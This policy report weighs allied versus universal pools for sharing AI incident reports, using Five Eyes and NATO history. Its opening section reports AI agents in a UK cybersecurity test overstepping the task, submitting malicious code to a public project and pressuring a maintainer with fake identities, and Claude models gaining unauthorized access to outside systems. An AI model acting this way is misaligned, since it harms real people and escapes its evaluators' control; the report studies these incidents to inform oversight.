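# Allied clubs or universal membership for sharing AI incident reports between governments

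## What governments would share about AI incidents, and the two ways to choose members

An AI incident is an event in which the failure, misuse or compromise of an AI system causes harm or, in a near miss, could have caused it. A few companies in a few countries build the most capable general-purpose models, known as frontier models, but people almost everywhere use them, so a fault found in one country is often present in others. This gives governments a reason to exchange reports. Governments that set up a standing pool, where each member submits its reports and can read the others', must decide whom to admit. In a restricted pool, the existing members choose who may join, usually allies. A universal pool is open to every state on the same terms.

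### The British test of July 2026

On 28 July 2026, security staff at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), the government body that tests advanced AI models in Britain, noticed unusual data leaving one of its research systems. The institute had given AI agents (models that work through long tasks on their own) a cybersecurity puzzle in a simulated network. Its testers had allowed internet access and switched off the developers' filters against misuse to see the most the models could do. According to AISI's *Incident Report* of 4 August, the testers ran the exercise 122 times across seven models. In ten runs, an agent went beyond the puzzle and acted against real people or organisations, 19 times in all.

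Seventeen of those actions came from Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, both American models. In *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026), Anthropic found that Mythos 5 had overstepped in nine of 43 runs. In the most serious case, the model submitted malicious code to a public software project and used fake identities to pressure a maintainer to accept it, but the maintainer refused. AISI stopped all the runs within about an hour of the alert and found no resulting harm. AISI (2026) repeated that finding on 23 October in a longer inquiry into the model's behaviour. The event was therefore a near miss, though AISI admitted that the margin had been narrow in several cases.

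Many governments had reason to hear about the incident. The United States is home to both developers and to GitHub, which hosts the software project. The maintainer's home country, if it was not Britain, had a resident under pressure from another government's test, which is diplomatically awkward. Governments with testing institutes of their own perhaps needed the warning most, since AISI describes open internet access and disabled filters as common practice in frontier evaluations. Governments of countries with other AI developers needed it too. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) replayed the test in simulation and found similar results in models from other providers. Because the code was open source and programmers anywhere can reuse it, it is hard to name a country with no interest in the incident.

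Before going public, AISI told GitHub, the GitHub users whom the agent had contacted, and other affected parties. Its public post mentions no foreign government, but officials may have contacted the US government without recording it there.

From 4 August, a week after the discovery, every government could read about the incident on AISI's website. Publication is the most universal way to share a report, and for this event it may have achieved most of what a pool would. But a week is a long delay if other institutes are running the same kind of test. Ortega (2025), in *A proposal for an incident regime*, wants AI companies to alert a national agency within 24 hours of discovering an incident. Publication also requires an organisation willing to publish. AISI is a research body whose job is to find and describe such behaviour. An intelligence service that had learned of AI misuse from an informant,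 or a ministry whose own system had failed, would be far less likely to publish.

On 30 July, Anthropic disclosed three related incidents from its own testing, in which Claude models had gained unauthorized access to real outside systems during cybersecurity evaluations. The model had been told it had no internet access, but a configuration error had connected it. Anthropic added a fourth case in *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026). It dated from January, and a first search of roughly 141,000 transcripts had missed it. A pool in the spring of 2026 would have held nothing about the January incident, whoever its members were, because nobody had found it yet.

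### Four levels of incident information

A government deciding whom to tell about an AI incident will first consider what its report contains. Incident information comes at four levels, each more useful to specialists and more dangerous if misused than the level below.

Counts and general lessons are at the bottom. These include AISI's figures and its advice that other evaluators restrict internet access, watch tests while they run, and assume that a capable model may step outside its task. Sharing this information helps anyone who tests or buys AI systems, and the harm is mainly to the developer's reputation, if the count names the model. The larger risk is that readers misinterpret the numbers. *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI* (Wei and Heim, 2025) reviews reporting in nine American industries and cites a hospital study in which 82% of reported safety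 incidents did no harm and fewer than 1% did major harm. It also cites an estimate that near misses occur up to 300 times as often as harmful events. If AI is similar to medicine in this respect, a country that records near misses diligently could look many times worse than a neighbour that does not.

The next level up is a summary of a single event, covering what happened, when, with which system and to whom. A government needs this to warn its citizens or to judge whether its agencies run the same risk. Sharing at this level exposes the developer to lawsuits and regulators, and the victim to unwanted attention. The Record, a cybersecurity news site, wrote that the summer's disclosures had raised questions about liability and disclosure standards. The reporting body also exposes itself. AISI had to concede that it had accepted the risk of open internet access with earlier models and had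 not reconsidered quickly enough as models improved. Fear of this kind of exposure discourages reporting in other fields. In a survey that Wei and Heim cite, 72% of physicians said they would be more likely to report incidents if the law shielded the reports from use in court.

Governments would also share the technical causes of an incident. AISI listed several: the task was hard; in some runs, faulty instructions led the agent to believe, wrongly, that no permitted solution existed; nobody had told it to leave outsiders alone; and nobody monitored the test live. Järviniemi and colleagues examined the model's reasoning and found that Mythos 5 often concluded, on invalid grounds, that the people it was targeting were simulated. It also frequently attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it said that doing so would harm real people. Every developer and testing institute, including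 rivals, can use findings like these to check its own models.

Safety and security interests conflict at this level. Wei and Heim argue that sharing information about safety hazards is critical to learning, while sharing security vulnerabilities carries risks, and they concede that a single event often involves both. They also observe that developers can patch many security flaws, whereas unsafe model behaviour is probabilistic and harder to remove. An explanation of why a model misbehaves could therefore remain useful to an attacker well after the people responsible have read it.

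The top level covers details that would let a reader repeat the event, such as exact inputs or working attack code, and anything that would reveal how an intelligence service learned of it. Few people can put this material to good use. The developer needs it to fix the system, and an outside investigator may need it to check the developer's account. If it leaks, everyone who uses the system is at risk until the fix arrives, and a human source may be at risk for life. In the British case, Anthropic examined the transcripts itself, and AISI planned an independent review by METR, an organisation that evaluates AI models. AISI's public post explains the causes without giving steps that a reader could use to repeat the event.

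Before sharing a report, a government can sanitize it by removing names, sources and technical detail that would let someone repeat the incident. Wei and Heim describe similar layered systems in other industries, in which local bodies keep most of what they receive and send upward only what applies generally. The disagreement over membership is therefore mostly about sharing technical causes and that kind of detail. Few governments would object to sharing a count of incidents with every country, so some designs give different members different amounts of detail.

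### The case for each arrangement

The argument for a restricted pool is that officials have to write each report with the least trusted reader in mind, and any new member could be that reader. If enough members join, the reports will contain only what their authors would have been willing to publish, which defeats the purpose of the pool. Existing pools try to prevent this with originator control, the rule that whoever supplies information decides who else may receive it, but keeping the membership small is the simplest protection.

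Companies may reason the same way when deciding what to report to their own governments. Frontier Model Forum's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response for Frontier AI Risks* (2026), a brief from an industry body, distinguishes voluntary sharing among peers from formal reports to an authority, and warns that firms will limit what they share if sharing triggers a duty to report. A firm that expects its government to forward a report to dozens of other governments has a similar reason to include less in it.

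The Forum also runs a restricted pool for companies, which is already operating. Under an agreement of March 2025, Anthropic, Amazon, Google DeepMind, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI exchange information about vulnerabilities, threats and dangerous capabilities, and each may use what it receives only for listed safety and security purposes. The Forum says the first year brought concrete safety improvements at member firms, but it gives no figures and is judging its own project. Still, competitors did agree to tell each other about weaknesses. All six companies are American or American-owned and answer to much the same courts. Governments have no common court to enforce confidentiality, so the example applies to them only in part.

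These firms have built what economists would call a club good, a benefit that members can share without using it up and can keep from outsiders. The power to exclude gives members leverage over free riders, who read the reports without contributing any. *AI Security Priorities* (Gekker, Steratore and colleagues, 2026) is an agenda based on interviews and a workshop with industry, government and civil society experts. It recommends mechanisms against free-riding and mentions reporting requirements tied to access as a standard one. Its recommendations are meant for companies and national agencies, and a state that has stopped contributing is harder to expel than a firm, particularly if it is an ally with troops on the same border. Gekker, Steratore and colleagues also warn that the pool of reports is itself a valuable target. An intruder would learn more from a single break-in if the reports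 were more candid.

An incident report is a club good because members can withhold it from governments outside the pool, but its benefits can spread further. If Anthropic repairs a model after reading a report, its customers in every country get the repaired model, whether or not their governments belong. Excluding others can also harm members, because a testing institute outside the pool that never received the warning can repeat the mistake and harm a software project that all the members rely on.

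That second possibility is the main argument for universal membership. Gekker and colleagues write that when one organisation discovers a failure, others often don't learn of it until it recurs, and sharing reports only within a club leaves that problem in place for everyone outside it. Allied countries also won't be the only ones with highly capable models for long. AISI found that two Chinese models with freely downloadable weights, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, matched the cyber abilities of closed frontier models released four to seven months earlier. A model that can carry out attacks may not tend to do so unasked, but the simulations found that tendency in several providers' models. By early 2027, an institute or company in almost any country could therefore have a comparable incident with a model it had downloaded for free.

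A universal arrangement would also collect reports from more people, since most AI users live outside any likely group of allies. Reports of collisions between aircraft and wildlife in the United States show the value of having many sources. In a study that Wei and Heim discuss, one central system supplied most of these reports, but at least ten others contributed, and air traffic staff added information to many reports that had already come in from elsewhere. Wei and Heim expect knowledge of AI incidents to be similarly scattered among developers, the firms that build on their models, and users.

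A universal arrangement could easily have many eligible members but receive few reports. American aviation's confidential reporting system has received more than two million reports since 1975. But when the railway regulator copied it, only 23 of about 800 railway companies took part, and some of those later withdrew because they thought it ineffective.

The two arrangements also claim legitimacy, or acceptance as rightful by those they affect, on different grounds. Political scientists distinguish input legitimacy, which comes from having a say in the rules, from output legitimacy, which comes from getting results. A universal arrangement offers every state a say, while a restricted pool offers outsiders none and has to justify itself to them by results, which they can see only if members share warnings with them. This matters most for the Global South, the developing countries of Africa,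 Asia, Latin America and Oceania, most of which have no frontier developer. Their governments would have no vote in an allied pool and would depend on its members' goodwill for news of faults in products their citizens use every day. A seat in a universal body would not help them much more if its reports contained no useful information.

### What exists at the end of 2026

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), a body of mostly rich countries, issued the nearest thing to a common system in early 2025. *Towards a Common Reporting Framework for AI Incidents* provides a form with 29 criteria for describing an incident and leaves each country to respond under its own laws and policies. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025*, from the United Nations telecommunications agency, ITU, calls the framework a step towards standardised reporting worldwide. The framework lets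 governments describe an incident in the same terms, but each government decides separately whether to share its descriptions with others.

The OECD also runs a public monitor of AI incidents. The OECD (2026) explained at a conference in Singapore in January that it gathers cases daily from mainstream media around the world. It can therefore supply counts and summaries of events that journalists already know about, but nothing from confidential government files. In May 2024 the OECD defined an AI incident as an event in which an AI system's development, use or malfunction directly or indirectly causes harm. The British near miss hardly meets that definition, and the OECD uses a separate term, "hazard", for events that could plausibly lead to an incident.

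Any shared pool of incident reports would have to draw on national systems, and few existed when Wei and Heim surveyed them in July 2025. Only China and the European Union had adopted reporting mandates for general-purpose AI. The Chinese rule requires companies to report illegal content to the government and to give users a way to report problems, so much of what it collects may have little to do with safety as an evaluator in London would understand it. Wei and Heim also found that international bodies had called for AI incident reporting but that none had put it into practice.

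Later documents suggest that not much has changed. In May 2026 the Frontier Model Forum was still only exploring how to share information with governments, and in July Gekker and colleagues listed dedicated incident-sharing systems among the things left to build. AISI signed an agreement with its Australian counterpart in May, issued a joint statement with Germany in June, and in July published an assessment of a Chinese model, Kimi K3, made with CAISI, the American testing body. AISI's summaries of this work cover research, evaluation and risk management, but do not mention exchanging incident reports. Apart from bilateral contacts, then, governments have a common reporting form but no publicly known system for pooling the reports. Allies may be passing such reports through intelligence channels without announcing it. The heads of the cyber agencies in the Five Eyes, the intelligence partnership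 of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, have already jointly called for stronger defences as AI advances, so they are at least in touch on the subject.

Governments have no shared pool of AI incident reports to study, so most of the evidence has to come from older arrangements for sharing intelligence and reports of reactor faults and disease outbreaks, and from AI bodies that exchange something other than incident reports. Four questions apply to all of them.

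1. Does the information leak? Leakage is the passing of shared information to someone its provider did not intend to have it. It matters little for counts and a great deal for repeatable detail. Members who merely expect a leak may hold reports back, and that damage is harder to see than a leak itself.
2. Do those it affects accept the arrangement as legitimate, outsiders as well as members, and do they accept it because they have a say or because it serves them?
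3. What do members miss when China or the Global South is outside? China has frontier developers whose failures would go unreported to the pool. The Global South has a large share of the users, who may notice faults that developers do not.
4. Does exclusion deepen rivalry? The fear is of a security dilemma, in which one state's defensive step makes another feel less safe and respond in kind. Officials in Beijing might take a pool of allied reports on Chinese models for a catalogue of weaknesses to exploit, and build a rival pool. This is the hardest of the four to answer from history, because states mostly exclude those who were already their rivals.

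## Five Eyes, a closed pool of five governments

Five Eyes is the best-known restricted pool. Its members exchange signals intelligence, which their agencies gather by intercepting communications and other electronic signals. They share by default, and a member that wants to withhold something has to say so. No group of governments has promised anything like this for AI incidents, so Five Eyes shows how much a few trusting allies can share and which problems they still have.

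### From two members to five

American and British codebreakers worked together against Germany and Japan in the Second World War. On 5 March 1946 their governments made this cooperation permanent in a secret agreement, now known as UKUSA. The agreement expanded to include Canada in 1948, and Australia and New Zealand in 1956, according to *Declassified UKUSA Signals Intelligence Agreement Documents Available* (2010), an announcement by the National Security Agency (NSA), the American signals intelligence agency. The two founders had promised not to tell outsiders that the agreement existed. GCHQ, the NSA's British counterpart, did not officially acknowledge it until 2006, according to Newsday's *Details of Cold War intelligence pact published*.

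Canada, Australia and New Zealand did not join as equals. The NSA's *UKUSA Agreement* (1955), which officials revised in 1955 and 1956, still has only two parties, the United States and Britain. The agreement did not treat other Commonwealth countries as outsiders, so long as they followed the same security rules. American officials could make arrangements with Australian or New Zealand codebreakers only through the British or with British approval, but with Canada they only had to hear the British view first. The pool therefore grew by admitting countries that one founder already worked with closely, and the two founders continued to write the rules.

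Those rules are public only up to about 1961. Privacy International, a campaign group, sued for newer documents in 2017, and the NSA gave it some appendices from 1956 to 1961 but not the current agreement. The members may have changed the rules a good deal since then, although the NSA still described UKUSA in 2010 as the foundation of its work with Britain.

### One report from collector to reader

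Under the NSA's 1955 text, the partners exchange intercepted messages, decryptions, translations and analysis without restriction, unless one party gets the other's agreement to exclude something. Either party may withhold methods and techniques without the other's agreement, but it must notify the other and describe what it is withholding well enough to convey its significance. An AI pool could borrow this rule. A government that did not want to circulate working attack code could still tell the others that it had some, which model it worked against and how serious the flaw was, so they would know whom to ask.

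The NSA's *British-U.S. Communication Intelligence Security and Dissemination Regulations* (1946), the security rules that accompanied the first agreement, set out how the two countries labelled and shared intelligence. If a British station intercepted an encrypted foreign telegram in 1946, the raw intercept was classified only as confidential, and the British were to send the Americans a copy promptly, without waiting for a request. Once analysts decrypted the telegram, it became top secret, and every sheet had to carry the code word CREAM. If they learned something only from the pattern of traffic, without reading the text, the result was secret and the code word was IVORY. Both countries used the same labels, so an American clerk knew how to treat a British document.

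The decrypted telegram then crosses the Atlantic with an officer courier or through a cipher channel that carries nothing else. In Washington it may go only to people who need it for their work. Security staff must normally first investigate each of them and then "indoctrinate" them, which means explaining the source and the duty of silence. That duty has no end date and continues even if the information appears in a newspaper. Each government maintains a complete list of its indoctrinated people, keeps their number to an absolute minimum, and tells the other which departments they work in and roughly how many there are.

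If one of these readers needs to warn an official who is not on the list, the reader must in effect write a sanitized report, rewording the message and leaving out the original's names, times and positions so that nobody can trace it to an intercept. Anyone who acts on the warning must also give the enemy another explanation for the action, for example by sending a reconnaissance flight first. If the Americans want to show the telegram to France, both founders must approve under the 1955 text.

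Originator control extends this veto to classified information of every kind. Privacy International's *Newly Disclosed Documents on the Five Eyes Alliance* (2018) quotes a security agreement that Britain and the United States made in 1961. Under the agreement, a government that receives information promises not to release it to a third government without the provider's approval, to protect it about as well as the provider does, and to use it only for the purpose given. The provider relies on the recipient to keep these promises.

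The rule also affects legitimacy inside the member countries, because governments have interpreted it as covering their own oversight bodies. A watchdog may therefore need a foreign agency's consent to see what its own government has received. Privacy International argues that this can cripple independent oversight, though it accepts that the rule can also protect people by keeping information from agencies that would misuse it. It cites the case of Maher Arar. Canada produced inaccurate intelligence about him and shared it with the United States, which detained him for 12 days and sent him to Syria, where he was tortured. When members of a pool share by default, they also pass on their mistakes. A false report about an AI system would do much less harm, but a developer that lost a government contract because of one would want somebody to be able to check it.

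Five Eyes has never sought either kind of legitimacy with the rest of the world. Other states have no say in it, and for sixty years its members did not admit to having an agreement. That may be tolerable for intercepted messages, which intelligence agencies are not expected to publish, but outsiders have a stronger claim to hear about faults in AI products that they use themselves.

### Four people who leaked

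Five Eyes has leaked badly at least four times since 2007, although it is about as small and as carefully guarded as a restricted pool can be. Supporters of restricted pools expect them to leak less than pools open to all governments.

Jeffrey Delisle, a Canadian naval intelligence analyst, walked into the Russian embassy in Ottawa in July 2007 and offered to sell secrets. According to CTV News' *Navy spy sentenced to 20 years for selling secrets to Russia*, he searched for classified material with the keyword "Russia", carried it out on floppy discs and memory sticks, and copied it into an email account he shared with his handler, so he never had to send a message. The Russians paid him about $3,000 a month. The Moscow Times' *Canadian Officer Gets 20 Years for Spying for Russia* (2013) notes that he had access to information from all five countries, and Delisle said that what he sold was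 never really Canadian but American, British and Australian. He continued for more than four years, until the FBI noticed suspicious payments and told the Canadian police. A court sentenced him to 20 years and, as the Public Prosecution Service of Canada's *Sentence in R. v. Delisle* (2013) records, fined him the $111,817 he had earned.

Edward Snowden worked for the NSA in Hawaii through a private contractor, as a systems administrator with access to far more material than an ordinary analyst. In 2013 he gave journalists a huge archive on the surveillance programmes of all five governments. Police stopped the partner of one of those journalists at Heathrow airport that year, and the British government told a court that he was carrying about 58,000 highly classified British documents. Another file from the archive showed that Australia had targeted the phone of Indonesia's president. The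 breach at an American office thus damaged Australia's relations with Indonesia, which recalled its ambassador and suspended some of its cooperation.

Cameron Ortis was far more senior. He ran a unit of Canada's federal police force, the Royal Canadian Mounted Police (RCMP), that saw the most secret information available to the force. Global News reported that this included intelligence from the Five Eyes partners. In 2015 he offered secrets to people the police were investigating. The sentencing decision, *R. v. Cameron Ortis* (Maranger, 2024), lists what he disclosed. He told the head of a company that supplied encrypted phones to organised crime that an undercover officer had approached one of his associates. He sent a man under investigation for money laundering part of a report showing that the five countries were jointly targeting a laundering network based in Dubai. He also tried to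 tell another suspect that a named person in Montreal was an informant for the American drug agency.

Nobody paid Ortis, and Maranger called his reasons a mystery. Ortis testified that he was trying to lure the suspects onto an encrypted service that an allied agency had secretly set up, but the jury did not accept that he had authority to do so. According to The Canadian Press' *Ex-RCMP intelligence official convicted in secrets case* (2026), he is appealing his conviction and 14-year sentence, prosecutors are appealing the length of the sentence, and he has been on day parole since February.

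Jack Teixeira was a low-ranking airman in the Massachusetts Air National Guard who did IT support and held a top-secret clearance, according to the Hawaii Tribune-Herald's *Pentagon leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in US prison*. In The Week's *Pentagon Discord leaker gets 15 years in prison*, an FBI official says he posted classified material on Discord, a chat platform popular with gamers, nearly every day for more than a year. The material ran to hundreds of pages, according to the U.S. Department of Justice's *Former Air National Guardsman Sentenced to 15 Years in Prison*, and the acting US attorney said that it included sensitive information involving allies. One item, listed in ABC7's *Pentagon secrets leaker Jack Teixeira sentenced to 15 years in prison*, was close to an incident report and concerned a foreign adversary's compromise of accounts belonging to an American company.

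All four were insiders with authorised access. No member government decided on any of these disclosures, and none of the five is publicly known to have deliberately passed an ally's secrets to an outsider. Choosing members carefully seems to have protected the pool against disloyal states, but it did little against disloyal or reckless individuals. In 2013 the US Office of the Director of National Intelligence counted more than five million people who held an American security clearance or were eligible for one, about 1.5 million of them at the top-secret level. Only some of them could see material from the pool, but the group is still far larger than the absolute minimum that the officials of 1946 had in mind.

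The number of member states also determined whose secrets each person could reach. If Canada had been outside the pool, Delisle would have had mostly Canadian material to sell, and Ortis could not have revealed a joint operation of the five. If the United States had exchanged intelligence with nobody, Snowden would have had few British or Australian files, but Teixeira would probably have leaked much the same documents.

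On this evidence, leaks depended more on how many people had access and how well they were checked than on how many governments were involved. Two of the four people worked for Canada, which has far fewer people with clearances than the United States, so the number of people with access can't be the whole explanation. But four famous cases are too few to calculate a rate, and they include only people who got caught.

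Membership also helped Canada catch them. The FBI's tip exposed Delisle, and the investigation of Ortis began with emails on the laptop of the phone company's head, whom American authorities had arrested in 2018. Canada remained a member, and the harm was mainly to its reputation. After Delisle's arrest, its security service warned that allies might send Canada less intelligence, and Maranger wrote that the country's standing among the partners "may never be the same".

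The practical lesson for an AI pool is to count readers as well as member states. If twenty governments each let three named specialists open the most dangerous reports, the pool has 60 readers. A pool of five governments that puts the same reports on a network with 100,000 users has far more potential readers. Records of who opens what would also help, since Delisle ran searches on one keyword for years and Teixeira opened hundreds of documents that an IT technician had little reason to read. Adding members still adds risk, particularly where trust between them is uneven, as it is among NATO's 32 members.

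### When an ally cuts off the supply

A member of a restricted pool can also lose access to what the others share for reasons unrelated to leaks. In 1984 New Zealand elected a government that had promised to keep nuclear weapons out of its ports. In early 1985 it refused a visit by the American destroyer USS *Buchanan* because the US Navy would not say whether the ship carried nuclear weapons. The United States stopped much of the intelligence it had been sending, ended most joint exercises, and in 1986 suspended its commitment to defend New Zealand. Originator control made the lost intelligence harder to replace, because Australia and Britain could not pass on American material without US permission.

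The break was never complete. New Zealand's signals intelligence agency kept working with its partners, and in 1989, during the dispute, it opened a new interception station at Waihopai. Full intelligence cooperation returned only in 2009, according to a leaked American diplomatic cable. Technical staff kept cooperating for more than twenty years despite the political disagreement, which suggests the pool is durable. But the dispute over ships left New Zealand with less information than its partners during those years.

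More recent restrictions have been narrower. CBS News reported in August 2025 that Tulsi Gabbard, the US director of national intelligence, had ordered agencies not to share information about the Russia–Ukraine peace negotiations with foreign governments, including the other four members. In November 2025 CNN reported that Britain had stopped giving the United States intelligence on suspected drug-smuggling boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on such boats were illegal and did not want to be complicit in them. Marco Rubio, the US secretary of state, called the CNN report false. If both reports are accurate, the United States, the largest member, and Britain, its closest partner, each withheld intelligence on a whole subject within a few months without leaving the pool.

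Members of an AI incident pool could expect the same treatment. A government that fined an American developer or banned one of its products might receive warnings about that developer's models late or not at all. The United States would have the most leverage because most Western frontier developers are American. Its June 2026 restrictions on foreign access to AI models show that it is prepared to limit what other countries receive. The risk would be greatest for a small member with no developer of its own, because it would have little to withhold in return.

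### What the five did about AI in 2026

On 22 June 2026 the heads of the five countries' cyber security agencies published a joint warning, titled *Five Eyes cyber security agencies statement on the AI shift* on the Canadian Centre for Cyber Security's website. They expect frontier models to transform both attack and defence in cyberspace within months. The statement gives business leaders mostly familiar advice, such as connecting fewer systems to the internet, installing security updates faster, replacing software that its maker no longer supports, limiting who can log in to critical systems, and rehearsing for a breach. The agencies describe their partnership as deep and their sharing of cyber threat information as critical to their collective security, but they do not mention reports of AI failures.

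Six officials signed the document, five of whom lead units inside their countries' signals intelligence agencies. The sixth heads the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, a civilian body. An AI incident pool among the five countries could therefore use the secure channels and cleared staff that these agencies already have. But the agencies' involvement would also give outsiders reason to distrust the pool, because some of these agencies break into foreign computer systems.

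Two months later, on 25 and 26 August, the five countries' home affairs and security ministers met in Sydney. Their *Five Country Ministerial 2024 Communique* (2024) already had a heading on AI security risks. This time, according to the Deccan Chronicle's *Five Eyes Nations Discuss AI To Combat Terrorism, Organised Crime*, Australia's home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said that the rapid growth in AI's capacity to cause harm had dominated the talks. The ministers' communiqué, the Australian Department of Home Affairs' *Five Country Ministerial 2026* (2026), records that they discussed which characteristics of an AI model might call for additional government scrutiny. They also shared lessons from their national tabletop exercises, in which officials talk through their response to an imaginary crisis.

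The communiqué creates no incident pool. It contains no duty to report, no common form and no list of recipients. The lessons the ministers recorded came from invented incidents, although three weeks before they met AISI had published its account of a real one, the British test of July. Officials may well have discussed that incident privately. The ministers also promised to work more closely with industry, including on "timely access to frontier models", which suggests they cared at least as much about getting access to the models as about hearing of failures.

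Two of the five, the UK and Australia, have a closer arrangement. AISI and its Australian counterpart signed an agreement this year to share insights on what frontier models can do, including in cyber attacks, according to SecurityWorldMarket's *UK and Australia pact on AI security risks* (2026). Capability findings are similar to incident reports, and the same staff could easily exchange both. If allies begin to pool incident reports, they may start with pairs of testing institutes like these, whose staff already know the technical material.

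### Why AI incidents are a different kind of information

Signals intelligence agencies collect their own material, so when GCHQ intercepts a message, the British government owns it from the start and can decide who sees it. Companies are the first to discover most AI incidents, through their logs or customer complaints, and a government learns of them only if the company reports them or an outsider notices.

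If Anthropic reports a failure to the American government, which passes it to Britain, Anthropic and Washington might each claim to be the originator, with the right to decide where the report goes next. Originator control between governments would not stop Anthropic from telling its customers in fifty countries or publishing the whole story, as it did with its own testing incidents in July 2026. A pool could ask companies to keep quiet until a fix is ready, but it could hardly impose the lifelong silence of the 1946 rules on firms that have to answer to customers, courts and shareholders.

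The 1955 text also forbids giving intercepted information to anyone who would exploit it commercially, unless the other party consents in each instance. Governments adopted that rule to prevent spies from enriching favoured firms, but in an AI pool the firm that built the faulty model usually needs the report most. The industrial annex to the Anglo-American security agreement of 1961 is a more useful precedent. Privacy International explains that under the annex Britain may pass classified material directly to a firm in Britain owned by an American company, if the firm has a reciprocal clearance and the releasing government's disclosure policy allows it. Google DeepMind, which is based in London and has an American parent, fits that description. An AI pool would need such a channel for every developer whose models its members use.

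Secrecy also serves a different purpose for intercepts than for AI incident reports. An intercept is valuable as long as the target does not know about it. The officials of 1946 held that a brief tactical advantage was generally not worth the risk of exposing a source, so they sometimes let an opportunity pass. An AI incident report is useless until somebody acts on it, and the action is often public, since a developer that changes its model changes it for every user. An attacker can then study what changed. The report may therefore need to stay secret for only days or weeks, and a pool designed to keep secrets for decades could easily hold a warning too long.

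The Five Eyes rules best suit the few reports in which an intelligence service learned of AI misuse from an intercept or an informant. The five governments can probably share those under the existing rules, without a new pool. The system of labels and sanitized versions would also suit reports that contain working attack code. Clearances and couriers would slow the sharing of counts, summaries and most technical causes, and keep them from many of the engineers who could use them.

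Five Eyes is also a poor guide to what an AI pool would miss by leaving out China and the Global South. Its members learn about outsiders by spying on them, so they don't need reports from Beijing. In an AI pool, the same five governments could test downloadable Chinese models, as AISI and its American counterpart have done, but they would not see the failures that Chinese companies record internally. They would hear from users in Lagos or Jakarta only if those users complained to a developer that reports to one of the five. The governments could try to fill these gaps by spying, but they would then hesitate to act on what they learned for fear of exposing the source.

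The history also doesn't show how much the pool added to rivalry. Britain and the United States made their agreement as the Soviet Union was replacing Germany as the main threat, so the hostility existed before the exclusion. But if the five governments shared AI incident reports through the same system, Chinese officials would have stronger grounds to see the pool as a catalogue of weaknesses, since the reports would go to agencies whose work includes breaking into foreign networks.

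## NATO, a pool of 32 members with uneven trust

NATO, the military alliance of the United States, Canada and 30 European countries, has more than six times as many members as Five Eyes. Its members have promised to defend one another but not to share all their intelligence. In an AI incident pool of this size, as in NATO, a few members would probably have a great deal to report, many would have little, and most would trust some partners much more than others.

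### How intelligence reaches the alliance

NATO collects little intelligence itself, though it flies radar aircraft and a few surveillance drones. David Cattler, then its intelligence chief, said in The Cipher Brief's *Intelligence in the Age of New Global Alliances* that he mostly received the allies' judgments on an issue. A NATO official may therefore learn what French analysts think of a Russian exercise without learning which intercept or informant their view is based on.

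Each ally chooses what intelligence to release to the others. According to *Trust (in) NATO* (Ballast, 2017), when the alliance's first intelligence chief, a former deputy head of German foreign intelligence, arrived in late 2016, his American deputy told him that he would see only what the United States had cleared for NATO. This was a large restriction because the United States supplies so much of the alliance's intelligence. Ballast cites an estimate that the United States met about 95% of NATO's intelligence needs in the 1999 Kosovo war.

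Common security rules, including originator control, protect whatever the allies release. The NATO Office of Security writes the standards and checks that members follow them. Each country's own security authority then vets officials and decides who may read which documents. An ally that contributes a report therefore relies on 31 other governments to choose well who reads it.

Ballast found that intelligence services prefer to exchange information with one partner at a time, case by case, and advised the new chief not to press the services for their secrets. Ballast also argued that smaller groups of allies who trusted each other should be free to share more on a particular subject. Some already did so outside NATO. European security services, for example, assessed the jihadist threat together using a joint database hosted by the Dutch.

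Until 2017, even the intelligence that reached headquarters arrived in two streams, one civilian and one military, and representatives of the same country sometimes disagreed openly in meetings. NATO then merged the two staffs into a Joint Intelligence and Security Division. Its first chief wrote that reorganising 270 people had not been easy but that output was already up by about 25% (NATO, 2017). But Ballast reports that some civilian services objected to their military colleagues sharing intelligence about the Baltic with Sweden and Finland, which were not yet members, and that Romania led an effort to shelve the main system for exchanging military intelligence because it was allegedly unsafe.

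The NATO Intelligence Fusion Centre, in eastern England, is the closest thing the alliance has to a working pool. According to *Intelligence sharing in NATO* (Gordon, 2017), the allies could not agree to establish it officially or even agree on its name, so the United States sponsored it and other countries joined by signing a memorandum. It opened in 2006, and by 2010 every ally except Iceland and Luxembourg had sent staff.

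Analysts from all these countries work together in one building. Each country has a small room outside with a secure line to its capital, where its officers can request a shareable version of a document. The centre's reports go to every ally, but they are not "agreed intelligence", so the governments don't all have to approve the wording first.

An AI incident pool could begin in the same way, with one sponsor and whichever governments were willing. Not needing every member's approval would matter even more for AI, since a warning may be useful for only a few weeks. But the pool would depend on its sponsor. An American always commands the Fusion Centre, and the United States would be the obvious sponsor of an allied AI pool too.

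### Two spies, one at headquarters and one in a new member state

Rainer Rupp, a West German, worked in the economics unit at NATO headquarters in Brussels. He had been an agent of the Stasi, East Germany's secret police, since his student days. According to the Los Angeles Times' *Spy Gets 12-Year Term in Germany* (1994), he checked out 1,737 documents between 1977 and 1989 and photographed them at home. They included plans for using nuclear weapons, figures on troops and arms, and descriptions of NATO's alarm systems. The Stasi passed the material to the KGB, the Soviet intelligence service.

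People knew Rupp had been a leftist, but he recalled in The Berliner's *The spy who saved the world* that they put it down to youthful enthusiasm. NATO never caught him while he was active. After East Germany collapsed, its files revealed a spy code-named Topaz, and in 1993 newly recovered records led German investigators to Rupp. A court sentenced him to 12 years in prison in 1994. By then the Soviet Union no longer existed, and many of the stolen plans were presumably out of date.

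The case also suggests that reducing secrecy may not be enough to ease rivalry, since reading NATO's plans did not calm Moscow. By 1983, Rupp had been supplying documents for six years. Yet that November Soviet officials suspected that a NATO exercise, Able Archer, was cover for a surprise nuclear attack, and Soviet forces went on alert, as the Wilson Center's *East German Spying Reveals NATO War Plans* recounts. Showing Chinese officials an allied pool's reports might likewise fail to convince them that its purpose was defensive.

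Herman Simm, a former Soviet police colonel who worked in Estonia's defence ministry, began spying for Russia in 1995, nine years before Estonia joined NATO. After accession he ran the country's National Security Authority, where much of his job was looking for spies. The authority checked officials' backgrounds and decided who could see NATO documents.

*New Documents Reveal Truth on NATO's 'Most Damaging' Spy* (Schmid and Ulrich, 2010), an article in the German magazine Der Spiegel, reported on the alliance's classified 141-page damage assessment, which described stolen intelligence analyses and details of encryption systems. In 2006, Simm attended a counter-espionage conference in the Netherlands where participants received a CD naming all known and suspected Russian spies in NATO, and his copy went to Moscow.

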